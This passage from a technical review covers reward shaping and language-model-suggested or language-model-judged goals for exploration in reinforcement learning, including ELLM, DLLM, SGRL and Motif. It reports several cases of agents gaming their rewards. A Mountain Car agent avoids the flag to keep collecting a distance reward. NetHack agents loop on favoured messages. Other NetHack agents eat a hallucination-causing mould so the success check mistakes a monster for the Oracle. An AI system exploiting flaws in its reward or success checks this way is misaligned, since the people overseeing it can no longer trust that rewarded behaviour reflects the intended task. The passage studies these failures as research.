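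| Extra reward | Training steps, α = 0.005 | Final episode length | Training steps, α = 0.025 | Final episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Converted only | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Did not learn | 634.7 |
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Did not learn | 634.8 |

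With the larger bonus, the agent learned almost five times as fast from the converted version with the average subtracted as from the ordinary version, and it found shorter routes. These runs also used a higher discount factor, which made the task harder. With the smaller bonus, the agent learned slightly faster from the ordinary version. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easy tasks the agent may learn too early that the converted bonus is worth nothing in the end.

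In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object to taking the bonus back at the end of each episode, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. They let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced during training. If this potential has an upper limit and never falls, then after enough training it can barely rise further, so the agent can gain little by pursuing it at the expense of the task.

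They tested the idea on Mountain Car, in which a car starts in a valley and loses 1 point per time step until it reaches a flag on one slope. To get there, it must first build up speed by driving up the opposite slope. Lidayan and colleagues tried three extra rewards:

- A direct reward for distance from the bottom of the valley made the agent move further at first, but it then learned to avoid the flag so that it could keep collecting the reward.
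- Using the same distance as an ordinary potential prevented this but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back.
- Using the greatest distance reached so far in training as the potential helped the agent reach the flag sooner, without reward hacking.

The same approach could help with the noisy television problem. Lidayan and colleagues propose a potential based on the agent's best accuracy so far at predicting a fixed set of events. Watching static cannot keep raising that accuracy, so the agent cannot keep earning reward from it.

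### Learning the extra reward

These methods rely on someone to choose a bonus or a potential. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, introduced EXPLORS, in which the agent learns its own. It trains on

task reward + learned reward + λ/√N(s),

where N(s) counts visits to similar states and λ sets the size of this novelty bonus. The learned reward rises for actions that have brought more task reward than the agent usually gets from that state.

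Devidze and colleagues analysed a simplified learner in a corridor with a reward at one end only. If the agent starts 20 cells from the reward and 40 cells from the other end, it needs more than 500,000 steps on average to learn the best policy from the task reward alone. The learned reward does not help by itself, because the agent has to find some task reward first. The novelty bonus alone reduces the number to 1,240 steps, and the learned reward and the bonus together reduce it to at most 62.

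They also tested EXPLORS on a task with a goal at one end of a line and ten keys at the other, only one of which worked. It learned better than ordinary training and four other methods. When the goal gave a reward of 0.01 even without the right key, the three methods that learned a reward without a novelty bonus did worse than ordinary training, because their agents tended to settle on collecting this small reward. EXPLORS needs no human knowledge of the task, but its learned reward is not in potential form, so the 1999 guarantee does not apply. Devidze and colleagues tested it only in simple environments.

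### Changing the reward during training

Designers can also choose when to add a shaping reward. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) based the timing on toddlers, who explore freely at first and later pursue particular goals. Their agents began with a reward only for reaching the goal, and later also received a potential-based reward for getting closer to it. They tried making the switch after about one twelfth, one sixth or one quarter of the training, and compared this with using either reward throughout and with switching in the opposite direction.

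| Task | Goal reward only | Distance reward throughout | Distance reward added after 1/12, 1/6, 1/4 | Distance reward removed (best of three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0 | 64.2 | 65.5, 65.7, 94.2 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 142.5 | 139.7 | 138.7, 63.4, 168.9 | 142.4 |
| Cart and pole | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2, 14.6, 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0, 21.9, 25.8 | 17.6 |

Adding the distance reward later gave the best score on every task, but on the first three tasks this depended on adding it at the right time. On the robot arm, two of the three switching times did about as well as using the distance reward throughout. Park and colleagues tried three switching times and reported the best, but tried only one setting for each comparison without a switch, which favours their method. The maze results are more convincing because all three switching times beat every alternative.

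The study compares its results with Edward Tolman's experiments on rats in mazes. Rats that explored without food before finding it at the goal later outperformed rats that had received food all along. The agents may benefit similarly from early exploration, but the study used no data from toddlers, so it does not show that the timing matches human development.

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's unsuccessful developmental schedule rewarded the agent even for turning on the spot. A potential-based distance reward gives no net reward for going round in circles, which may be one reason the toddler-inspired schedule did better. However, the pseudocode that Park and colleagues published does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, so the guarantee that the task stays unchanged does not strictly hold for episodes of limited length. The leftover reward favours ending near the goal, so it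 probably did little harm here.

### Priors about the reward itself

So far, the designer has given the agent a task reward. When the agent has to infer the reward from people's behaviour or choices, human knowledge can instead take the form of assumptions about what the reward is likely to be.

In *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2022) studied an agent that infers the reward from choices between pairs of attempts. They assumed that some moments in an attempt affect the choice more than others, used two other networks to estimate which ones, and used these estimates to guide the inferred reward. On an 8 × 8 grid, the agent learned a suitable reward from 40 comparisons, while the method they built on needed 96. A program made the choices without error, so the result may not carry over to real people.

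An expert who already knows where things are doesn't need to look for them, so an agent that copies the expert's demonstrations never learns to look. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*. In their main example, gold is behind one of two doors and a tiger is behind the other, with equal probability. The reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for meeting the tiger, and −1 for listening for the tiger. The expert knows where the tiger is and always opens the door with the gold without listening.

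An agent that cannot see where the tiger is sees the expert open each door about half the time. If it copies this, it can expect

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45.

If listening always reveals which door the tiger is behind, an agent that listens once and opens the other door earns 10 − 1 = 9 with no discounting (γ = 1). The demonstrations do not show this option or give any information about the penalty for listening.

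In Vuorio and colleagues' method, the agent first infers a reward that would explain the expert's choices, given that the expert knew where the tiger was. The designer then lists the states in which the agent can explore and supplies a prior for how rewarding they are, as a fraction k of the highest possible reward. Finally, the agent works out the best plan given its uncertainty about the doors.

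Here k can range from −10, which makes listening as bad as meeting the tiger, to 1, which makes it as good as finding the gold. The true penalty for listening corresponds to k = −0.1. If the agent has correctly inferred the other rewards and listening is perfectly reliable, listening once and then opening a door has a value of 10k + 10. This beats guessing whenever k is above −5.5, so even a rough prior is enough to make the agent listen.

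The prior matters more when listening is unreliable. Suppose the agent hears the tiger behind the door where it really is 85 per cent of the time. If it opens the other door after listening once, its expected reward is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After hearing the tiger behind the same door twice, it is 97 per cent sure, and its expected reward is about 6.7. How often it should listen now depends on the cost of listening. In experiments, agents with a higher k listened longer and found the gold more often, but at k = 1 they never opened a door.

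The method also worked in a larger grid world that the agent saw as an image. Intermediate values of k produced about as much exploration as a reward written by hand, while an agent without the prior began by choosing a door at random. The designer still has to know in advance where exploring is possible, and the experiments gave the agent an exact method for inferring where the tiger was.

### When the prior should change the result

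A potential is useful when people know how to reach a goal but have no preference about the route. When they do care how the agent behaves, the extra reward should change which policy is best. Penalties for departing from human behaviour can do this, as can penalties based on how people move.

Flageat, Arulkumaran and Bharath (2020), in *Incorporating Human Priors into Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, trained a simulated robot arm with three joints to reach for targets. Their task reward paid for each reduction in distance to the target. These payments add up in the same way as a potential, so a successful movement earned 1 in total before discounting, however roundabout it was. To favour more human-like movements, they used

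reward = task reward − Σ w × cost,

where w is the weight of each cost. The five costs were for time taken, energy used, distance from the straight line to the target, sudden changes in the velocity of the hand, and sudden changes in the velocity of the joints. Each cost was the square of the measured quantity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In potential form, these costs would have had no effect on which movement was best.

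Flageat and colleagues trained a separate agent with each cost at a weight of 0.1. All the agents learned to reach the target.

| Average measure | People | Task reward alone | Energy cost added | Hand-velocity cost added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per unit of distance | 0.36 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Path length (straight line = 1) | 1.2 | 3.82 | 2.97 | 3.44 |
| Number of peaks in speed | 1.25 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

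Each penalty also improved most of the measures it did not target. The energy penalty, for example, made movements slightly faster than the time penalty did. Even so, the arm's paths remained more than twice as long as people's. The human figures come from earlier studies in which people reached for targets in different tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

Flageat and colleagues also tried adding the penalties after training, to an agent that plans its movements with a learned model. This lets the designer change the penalties' weights without training a new agent, but the effects were weaker. The time penalty made no difference, probably because the agent did not plan far enough ahead for it to matter.

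## Language models that suggest goals to explore

To make an agent explore sensibly, a designer could list sensible goals and reward each one, as Hafner did with Crafter's 22 achievements, but every new environment would need a new list. Text written by people is a more general source of goals. A large language model learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of writing. People write about chopping trees and drinking water far more often than about drinking trees, so a model that predicts their writing well also learns which actions go with which things. Players could no longer use much the same knowledge when Dubey and colleagues masked the pictures in their game.

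*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced Exploring with Large Language Models (ELLM). This method prompts a language model to suggest useful things an agent could do in its current situation, then gives the agent an intrinsic reward for doing them. During pretraining, the agent receives no task reward.

Du and colleagues designed ELLM to meet the three requirements mentioned earlier: goals should be diverse, respect common sense and fit the context. An agent that has practised diverse goals is more likely to have practised something like its later task. Common sense rules out impossible goals and goals that people would not want, such as walking into lava. A language model can suggest diverse and sensible goals without knowing anything about the agent, but it needs a description of the scene to suggest goals that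 fit the context.

### How ELLM works

ELLM repeats the same steps throughout training:

1. A captioner describes the scene in words, including what the agent can see, what it is carrying and whether it is hungry, thirsty or tired.
2. The language model reads this description, along with a list of verbs the agent can use and two example scenes with good answers, and suggests several goals.
3. The program drops any goal the agent has already achieved in this episode.
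4. The agent acts.
5. A second captioner describes what the agent has just done, for instance "chop tree".
6. The program compares this caption with each remaining goal and pays a reward if one of them is close enough.

To make the comparison, ELLM uses SentenceBERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. If E(c) is the list for the caption and E(g) is the list for a goal, their cosine similarity is

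sim(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖).

This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With k goals remaining, the reward is

reward = max sim(c, gᵢ) over i = 1, …, k, if this is above a threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose T is 0.8, the agent can see a tree, some grass and a cow, and the language model suggests "cut down the tree" and "attack the cow". Three actions in a row might score as follows, using made-up similarities.

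| What the agent does | Similarity to "cut down the tree" | Similarity to "attack the cow" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chops the grass | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Chops the tree | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Chops the tree again | Goal dropped | 0.30 | 0 |

Chopping the grass gets no reward because its caption, though fairly close in meaning to the first goal, falls below the similarity threshold. Chopping the tree a second time gets no reward because that goal is no longer on the list. When Du and colleagues rewarded the agent for repeating goals, it learned only to repeat a few easy ones.

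The language model can also answer yes-or-no questions about goals that a program has listed in advance. ELLM then accepts a goal if the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". This suits environments with many possible goals that are easy to list.

### Results in Crafter

Du and colleagues first tested ELLM in their modified version of Crafter, which has 260 actions, including nonsensical ones such as "drink furnace". The captioners took their information directly from the game. The language model was Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code.

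The ELLM agent learned to unlock about 6 achievements per episode. An agent that received a list of the true goals available at each moment unlocked about 9. Agents that used random network distillation (RND) or active pre-training (APT) unlocked fewer than 3.

Another comparison measures how much common sense helps. One agent earned a reward the first time in each episode that it tried any action on a matching object, whether or not the action made sense, so trying to drink a tree earned as much as chopping it. This agent also unlocked fewer than 3 achievements. It differed from the agent with the true goals mainly in not knowing which goals were valid, so that knowledge added at least 6 achievements per episode. Codex provided about half of this benefit without seeing the game's list of achievements.

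Du and colleagues also checked the goals themselves.

| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense, such as "mine grass" | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the situation, such as making a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in Crafter, such as "make path" | 5.0% | 0% |

Goals that went against common sense made up almost a third of the rewarded goals, twice their share of the suggested goals. This happened mainly because the second captioner reported the action the agent tried rather than its effect. An agent facing grass can try to mine it, and the caption "mine grass" then matches the goal even though nothing useful has happened. But the agent cannot attempt an impossible goal, and it can rarely attempt one that is wrong for the situation, because the object is usually missing.

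Losing those two kinds of goal explains only part of the increase. Without them, goals against common sense would make up about 20 per cent of the total. The agent must therefore have carried out nonsensical suggestions more readily than sensible ones, perhaps because some were easy, such as those involving grass, which is common in Crafter. A captioner that reported results instead of attempts would have prevented many of these rewards.

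### Reusing the policy on a new task

This training is meant to prepare the agent for later tasks. Du and colleagues chose seven, including placing a table, making a wooden sword and planting two plants in a row. Simply continuing to train the same agent on the new task worked badly for every exploration method. Du and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to predict frequent rewards. When its usual actions earned much less than predicted, it lowered its estimates of their value and often unlearned even how to move around and interact with objects.

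They had more success with guided exploration. A new agent learns the task from scratch with the epsilon-greedy rule, but half of its random actions are replaced by actions from the pretrained policy, which no longer changes. Suppose the agent is facing a tree and the pretrained policy would chop it half the time. A purely random action is "chop tree" once in 260 attempts. Under guided exploration, the probability is

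0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/260 ≈ 0.25,

which is about 65 times higher. The advantage multiplies when a task needs several such actions in a row.

Guided exploration also avoids the main danger of reward shaping, which is that the added reward can change which policy is best. The new agent's only reward is the task reward, so the language model's suggestions influence only what the agent tries. If the pretrained policy has learned unhelpful behavior, the new agent wastes some exploratory actions on it but has no lasting incentive to copy it.

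With this method, ELLM was the only approach that had some success on all seven tasks. Results varied widely between tasks and runs because they depended on what each agent had happened to learn. For example, ELLM agents had usually learned to place tables and attack cows, but not to make wooden swords.

A version of ELLM that could read its goals had the best results on average. However, for each new task, Du and colleagues gave this version the sequence of smaller goals the task required, which the RND and APT agents did not receive. The version that could not read its goals is therefore the fairer comparison, and it also had some success on every task.

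### Tidying a house

ELLM's second test was in Housekeep, a simulated home where a robot has to put misplaced objects where they belong without being told where that is. *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) bases the correct places on the judgements of 372 people recruited online. Each person saw an object and a room, and sorted the places in the room into three groups: where the object would be in a tidy house, where it might be before someone tidied up, and where it was unlikely to be. Ten people judged each pairing of 268 kinds of object with 17 kinds of room. A place counts as correct if more than half of them put it in the first group.

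Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects each. They asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, whether each object belonged in each place. The robot earned a reward for picking up an object from a place the model's output marked as wrong, and for putting it down in a place marked as right. The robot had only basic actions such as moving forward, turning, picking up and placing.

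| Room | Misplaced objects | Correct places the model accepted | Wrong places the model rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peppermint, lamp, lantern, herring fillets, vase | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 | Lamp, sparkling water, plant, candle holder, mustard | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 3 | Pepsi cans, electric heater, helmet, golf ball, fruit snack | 50% | 94.0% |
| 4 | Chocolate, ramekin, pan, shredder, knife | 66.7% | 87.6% |

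The figures in the last column are less good than they look, because wrong places greatly outnumber correct ones. If a room offers 100 combinations of object and place, and 8 are correct, a model with the accuracy for room 3 would accept 4 correct combinations and 5 or 6 wrong ones. More than half of the placements it rewarded would then be mistakes.

In three of the four rooms, the ELLM agents put more objects in the right place during pretraining than agents trained on novelty. The advantage was much larger in rooms 1 and 2, where the language model identified most of the correct places. This pattern suggests that the language model's knowledge limits the agent's exploration, but four rooms are too few to establish this.

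Continuing to train the same agent on the real task worked well here, unlike in Crafter. Putting objects where a language model predicts they belong is nearly the same task as putting them where people think they belong, so the agent had little to unlearn. Guided exploration also worked, and it narrowed the gap between ELLM and the novelty methods.

### Missing goals

In Crafter, Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which an agent needs before it can get stone, iron or diamonds. An ELLM agent might make one by accident, but it would get no reward that would teach it to do so again. A nonsensical suggestion wastes some of the agent's time, but a missing one can be worse because it can keep the agent from everything that depends on the missing step.

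Du and colleagues propose several remedies, such as adding a novelty reward, giving the language model a record of what the agent has achieved so far, and training the model on the game. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) describes another approach, called DECKARD, for Minecraft. Codex predicts which items are needed to make which others. The agent then picks a goal at the edge of what it has confirmed, tries to carry out the steps, and records the links between items that it finds. Codex's predictions determine where the agent looks first, but the agent can add links that Codex left out.

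Another option is to have a language model judge events or tasks instead of proposing goals, as the methods Motif and OMNI do.

### False rewards from captions

In most of the Crafter experiments, the captions were correct because a program read them from the game. A robot in a real house would need a captioner that works from images. Du and colleagues tested a captioner trained on 847 human descriptions and 900 artificial ones. People worded the same event differently (for example, "You built a sword out of wood"), so the researchers lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5.

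The learned captioner missed 11 per cent of achievements on average, and it missed chopping grass every time. People had described that action by its result, collecting a sapling, and the program didn't match the two descriptions.

False rewards were more common. An agent that chopped a tree was also likely to earn the reward for chopping grass, because the two phrases share a word. In the made-up example above, chopping grass had a similarity of 0.60 to cutting down the tree, so it earned no reward with a threshold of 0.8 but would earn one with a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold accepts more descriptions of the right action, but also more wrong actions.

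ELLM unlocked fewer achievements with the learned captioner but still did fairly well. The test was easier than a real application would be, because the program used the captioner only after actions that the game had marked as successful. A captioner that also had to recognise failure could describe a failed attempt as a success, and the agent could be rewarded for it. If the agent learned to seek out such mistakes, it would be reward hacking.

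### Prompts and cost

The wording of the prompt also matters. The two example scenes in the original prompt contained seven goals, such as "drink water" and "attack cow". Agents earned rewards for ten different good goals, six of which were among those seven. Some of the common sense in the Crafter results therefore came from the people who wrote the prompt.

As a check, Du and colleagues wrote a prompt with one example scene and two goals, plus general instructions such as to use knowledge of Minecraft. The share of good suggestions fell from 64.9 to 34.1 per cent, and more than half of the rewarded goals went against common sense, but the agents still unlocked about as many achievements as before. This suggests that their success didn't depend much on the examples in the original prompt. It also shows that the share of good suggestions is a poor predictor of how well an agent explores,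 because an agent can ignore or quickly use up many bad goals as long as the list includes the ones it needs.

Asking a language model at every step is slow and expensive. Each request took 0.02 seconds, so the requests for a training run of five million steps would have taken about 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars. Du and colleagues avoided most of these requests by storing the answers and reusing them whenever the same description came up. That works in Crafter because its captions are short and leave out details such as how many trees are in view. It would work less well with free-form descriptions, which rarely repeat word for word. Smaller language models would have been cheaper, but their suggestions were worse.

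### Rewarding goals in imagined play

Codex and InstructGPT are far weaker than today's models, and later methods have also changed how the agent uses the suggestions. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Dreaming with Large Language Models (DLLM). Its agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and practises inside it by imagining sequences of 15 steps. In Crafter, the language model suggests five goals every ten steps of real play. When an imagined step matches a goal, the agent earns an intrinsic reward on top of the task reward. A goal can therefore affect the agent's behaviour many steps before it is reached.

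The reward for an imagined step is

α × Σ wₖiₖ,

where wₖ is the similarity between the predicted caption and goal k, iₖ is the current value of that goal, and α sets the overall size of the reward. A goal pays only the first time it is matched in an imagined sequence. To set iₖ, the program applies random network distillation to the goals instead of to images, so a goal that the language model keeps suggesting gradually loses its value.

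After a million steps in Crafter, DLLM scored 26.4 with GPT-4 and 24.4 with GPT-3.5. DreamerV3, a similar agent without language, scored 14.5. Dynalang, another agent with a world model, received the language model's goals but no reward for reaching them, and scored 16.4. This suggests that rewarding an agent for reaching the goals matters more than giving it the goals as information, although the agents differed in other ways too.

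GPT-4 is the stronger language model, but about 39 per cent of its goals did not fit the agent's situation, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-3.5, and a slightly larger share were impossible. However, 38 per cent of GPT-4's goals were both possible at that moment and new in the episode, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-3.5. As with the two ELLM prompts, performance seems to depend on whether the list contains something useful to do next. The difference in Crafter score between the two models had almost disappeared by five million steps, when the scores were 38.1 and 37.6.

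Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of the method were necessary:

- When the value of each goal stayed constant, agents did slightly better early on and much worse later.
- When goals could pay repeatedly in one imagined sequence, scores fell sharply.
- When the language model knew the game but not the agent's situation, scores fell but stayed above Dynalang's.
- Doubling α had catastrophic results, which Liu and colleagues attribute to agents pursuing the intrinsic reward instead of the task.

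The last result is the problem that potential-based shaping was designed to prevent. DLLM adds its reward to the task reward without putting it in potential form, so the designer has to find a suitable size for DLLM's reward by trial and error.

### Goals from a program

*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* introduces Structured Goal-guided Reinforcement Learning (SGRL), which reduces calls to the language model by having it write a goal-setting program once. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writes code that reads a description of the scene and returns three goals in order of priority. The program runs at every step without calling the model again, except to update the priorities every two million steps.

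A second model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the actions relevant to each goal, and the agent is restricted to these. The restriction starts loose, becomes strict by 40 per cent of the way through training and is gone by 80 per cent.

The researchers compared SGRL with ELLM on a faster version of Crafter, using DeepSeek-V3 as ELLM's language model. They also included PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no language model. All the agents trained for five million steps.

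| Method | Score | Deepest achievement level | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5 | 8 | – |
| SGRL | 33.8 | 8 | 1,850 |
| ELLM with DeepSeek-V3 | 28.4 | 6 | 90 |
| PPO | 24.8 | 6 | 13,530 |

SGRL was the only method that collected a diamond, first doing so after about 3.7 million steps. ELLM's lead over PPO is small relative to the standard deviation of PPO's score, which was 5.7. However, this test differed from the 2023 experiment because the researchers consulted ELLM's language model only once every 200 steps to save time and money, so many of its suggestions would have been out of date.

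The last column shows that PPO ran about 150 times as fast as ELLM and 7 times as fast as SGRL, so it could have taken far more than five million steps in the same time. Language model goals make the most sense where steps are slow or difficult to collect, as they are for a physical robot. In a fast simulator, letting the agent take more steps may require less time than using a language model to suggest goals.

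SGRL's results also show that trusting the language model too much can lower the score. After ten million steps, the full method scored 43.9. A version that kept the restriction strict throughout did well early on but ended at 38.5, below the 40.0 of a version with no restriction. Removing the priorities lowered the score more, to 35.3. The researchers also supplied part of the structure themselves, since their prompt asked for a program with a tree of tools to craft and a way to track achievements.

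### Images, actions and strategies

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could replace the separate captioner. *GoalLadder* (2025) uses one to discover goals incrementally, *Imagine, Verify, Execute* (2025) combines one with a memory to guide exploration, and *SENSEI* (2025) uses one to rank images by how interesting they are. With such a model, a designer no longer needs a program to read the game's state, but the model can still misread an image and reward the wrong thing.

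Language models can also suggest individual actions. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, combined a small language model with an agent that plans by searching through imagined futures. At the first step of each search, the probability of considering an action is

P(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_language(a),

with α = 0.5. If the agent's own policy gives "open the trapdoor" a probability of 0.02 and the language model gives it 0.60, the search starts with 0.31. Later steps use only the agent's own policy and its learned model of the game, so a suggestion that sounds sensible but leads nowhere loses out as the search looks ahead. The language model is also trained on the results, and its suggestions come to fit the game better.

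Xiong and colleagues tested this on four text adventure games. In two of them, the agent reached high scores much earlier than the same planner without a language model. In a detective game, the planner alone did better at first, but the agent overtook it. The method needs a way to check suggestions against experience. ELLM had no such check when Codex left out the wooden pickaxe.

An agent that is a language model can suggest its own plans. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent writes a strategy in words and then chooses actions that follow it. Agents trained this way learned to solve tasks that the original model had failed to solve even after many attempts.

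### Whose common sense?

People do not all agree on what is sensible, even about where to put things in a house. Kant and colleagues measured how much their participants agreed beyond chance. Agreement was only fair to moderate for about 90 per cent of the data, even after they dropped the two most discordant of every ten judgements. It was higher for tools and stationery, and low for fruit, medicine and packaged food, which people keep in different places.

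Under the majority rule, a place that six out of ten people chose counts as correct for everyone, so a robot with a perfect score could still put the medicine where a particular family would not look for it. Some of InstructGPT's recorded errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. For example, it accepted the living-room table as a place for a vase, but the majority had not put it there.

The text that language models learn from also covers some worlds better than others. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for goals in Minecraft, which people have written a great deal about, only 0.5 per cent were impossible. In Crafter, a much less familiar game, almost 11 per cent were. The comparison is rough because people checked the Minecraft goals and a program checked the Crafter ones. But it suggests that goals from a language model are least reliable in unusual environments, where a designer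 may also find mistakes hardest to notice.

The text that language models learn from contains prejudice as well as practical knowledge. Du and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for following a language model's suggestions could learn to act on harmful stereotypes. They propose filtering the suggestions, giving the model guidelines, or having it only answer yes-or-no questions about a list of goals that people have checked. The last option is the safest, but it loses much of the benefit of not writing the goals by hand.

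*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models choose goals as people do by comparing five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Some recipes contained clues to others. Nobody set the players a goal or paid them for learning, but they had to give every recipe in a surprise test at the end.

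People gradually worked out different recipes and then tended to practise them in rotation. They were right on 40 per cent of their turns during the game and on 64 per cent of the test questions about those six potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 were right more often than people during the game but did much worse on the test, because they mostly repeated potions they already knew how to make. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people and had a nearly perfect test score, but it spread its choices less evenly. Even Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, chose goals differently from people.

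Asking the models to act like the human participants made little difference. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap between game and test for GPT-5 and Qwen3 but did not make their choice of goals much more humanlike. Testing a newer model, GPT-5.4, on the same on-screen version that people played did not change the conclusions.

These models were choosing goals for themselves, not suggesting them to another agent. ELLM would also have prevented the most obvious fault, since it drops goals the agent has already achieved. It would not correct the lack of variety between runs. Molinaro and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model explored the potions in much the same way, while people differed from one another. Many agents that take their goals from the same language model may therefore all explore in the same way and miss the same things.

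## Language models that judge which events and tasks are interesting

ELLM could not teach an agent to make a wooden pickaxe because the language model never suggested one. A language model can instead judge events after they happen, so the agent can earn reward even for ones the model never suggested. Judging is also often easier than suggesting. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses both advantages. It has a language model compare pairs of events, then rewards an agent for the kinds of event the model prefers.

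Motif was tested in NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects objects. Each new game has a different dungeon, and a player who dies must start over. On 10 to 20 per cent of screens, the game prints a short message such as "The door opens." Motif uses these messages as captions, so it doesn't need a separate captioner.

### From comparisons to a reward

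Klissarov and colleagues recorded games of NetHack played by agents at different stages of training to increase the game score. They drew 500,000 pairs of moments from these recordings and showed the game messages from each pair to Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Llama 2 summarised its knowledge of NetHack, analysed the two messages, and chose the first, the second or neither.

They then trained a smaller neural network, the reward model, to give each message a score r that would explain these choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability of preferring message a to message b is

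P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Suppose "The door opens." has a score of 2 and "It's solid stone." has a score of 0. The formula gives a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, that the language model picks "The door opens." Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 5 and 3 would give the same result.

Training adjusts the scores to minimise a penalty, −ln P, for the choices the language model made. The penalty is 0.13 if the language model chose the door and 2.13 if it chose the stone. In the second case, training moves the scores towards each other or reverses their order. If the language model chose neither, the penalty is the average of the two, 1.13, which would fall to 0.69 if the scores were equal.

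The agent does not receive the raw score. Klissarov and colleagues rescaled the scores, set the lower half to zero because the language model's judgements were noisy, and used

intrinsic reward = r(m) / N(m)³,

where N(m) is how often message m has appeared in the current episode. Opening a second door therefore pays an eighth as much as opening the first, and opening a third pays a twenty-seventh. Without this division, agents fell into endless loops. The language model favoured messages about armour and weapons, but the agents had no action for using them and kept trying anyway.

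### Playing without the score

An agent trained on Motif's reward alone achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. Adding the two rewards gave a still higher score. The novelty rewards RND and NovelD gave little or no improvement over training on the score. A version that rewarded every message equally was not competitive either, so Motif's gains depended on which messages the language model chose.

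Motif also helped when the task reward was sparse. Two tasks rewarded the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, nor did agents that also received the RND reward. Motif made substantial progress on both tasks, even without the task reward. On an easier task, reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than RND but ended with a lower success rate.

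Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of this to rewards for events that lead to later benefits. Opening a door earns no points, but it often leads somewhere useful. The highest-scoring messages included ones about opening doors, finding hidden passages and moving boulders out of the way. This makes the reward resemble the potentials used in reward shaping, but it is not in potential form, so it isn't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

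In the comparison with score-trained agents, the method still used some information about the score. In the standard prompt, the researchers told Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, and mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. Agents still did well without these hints, but not as well as with them. The recordings also came from agents trained on the score, which would be impossible in a task without such a reward.

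The judgements contained mistakes. In one published example, Llama 2 preferred a message about a staircase going up because it mistook the staircase for a way deeper into the dungeon. It also tended to prefer longer messages. A reward model trained on many comparisons can average out random errors, but it will learn a consistent bias such as this preference for length.

### Prompts and pets

Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a designer can change the agent's behaviour by changing a sentence. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints, asking for gold led agents to collect 106 per cent more of it, and asking for combat led them to kill 150 per cent more monsters. Asking them to go down the dungeon increased descents by only 17 per cent.

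Agents trained with Motif's reward alone also fitted human expectations in how they treated their pet. Players start NetHack with a pet, and the game's score gives them a reason to kill it, partly because the pet can kill monsters that would have earned them points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33.4 per cent for those trained with Motif's reward alone, though the second figure varied widely between runs. When the prompt favoured combat, however, the reward model began to give high rewards to messages about attacking the pet.

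### Misalignment by composition

The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down, for a reward of 50. With both this reward and Motif's, agents succeeded about 30 per cent of the time but almost never went below the first level.

They had found another way to trigger the reward:

1. The agent survives for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mould, a monster whose body causes hallucinations.
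2. It kills the mould and eats it.
3. While hallucinating, the agent sees other monsters as characters from elsewhere in the game. It goes up to one and avoids attacking it.
4. If the monster happens to look like the Oracle before the hallucination wears off, the program that checks for success pays the reward.

Agents trained on the task reward alone did not discover this trick. Nothing suggests that Motif's reward alone would have led to it either, since that reward had generally produced sensible play. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour separately but produce reward hacking when added together.

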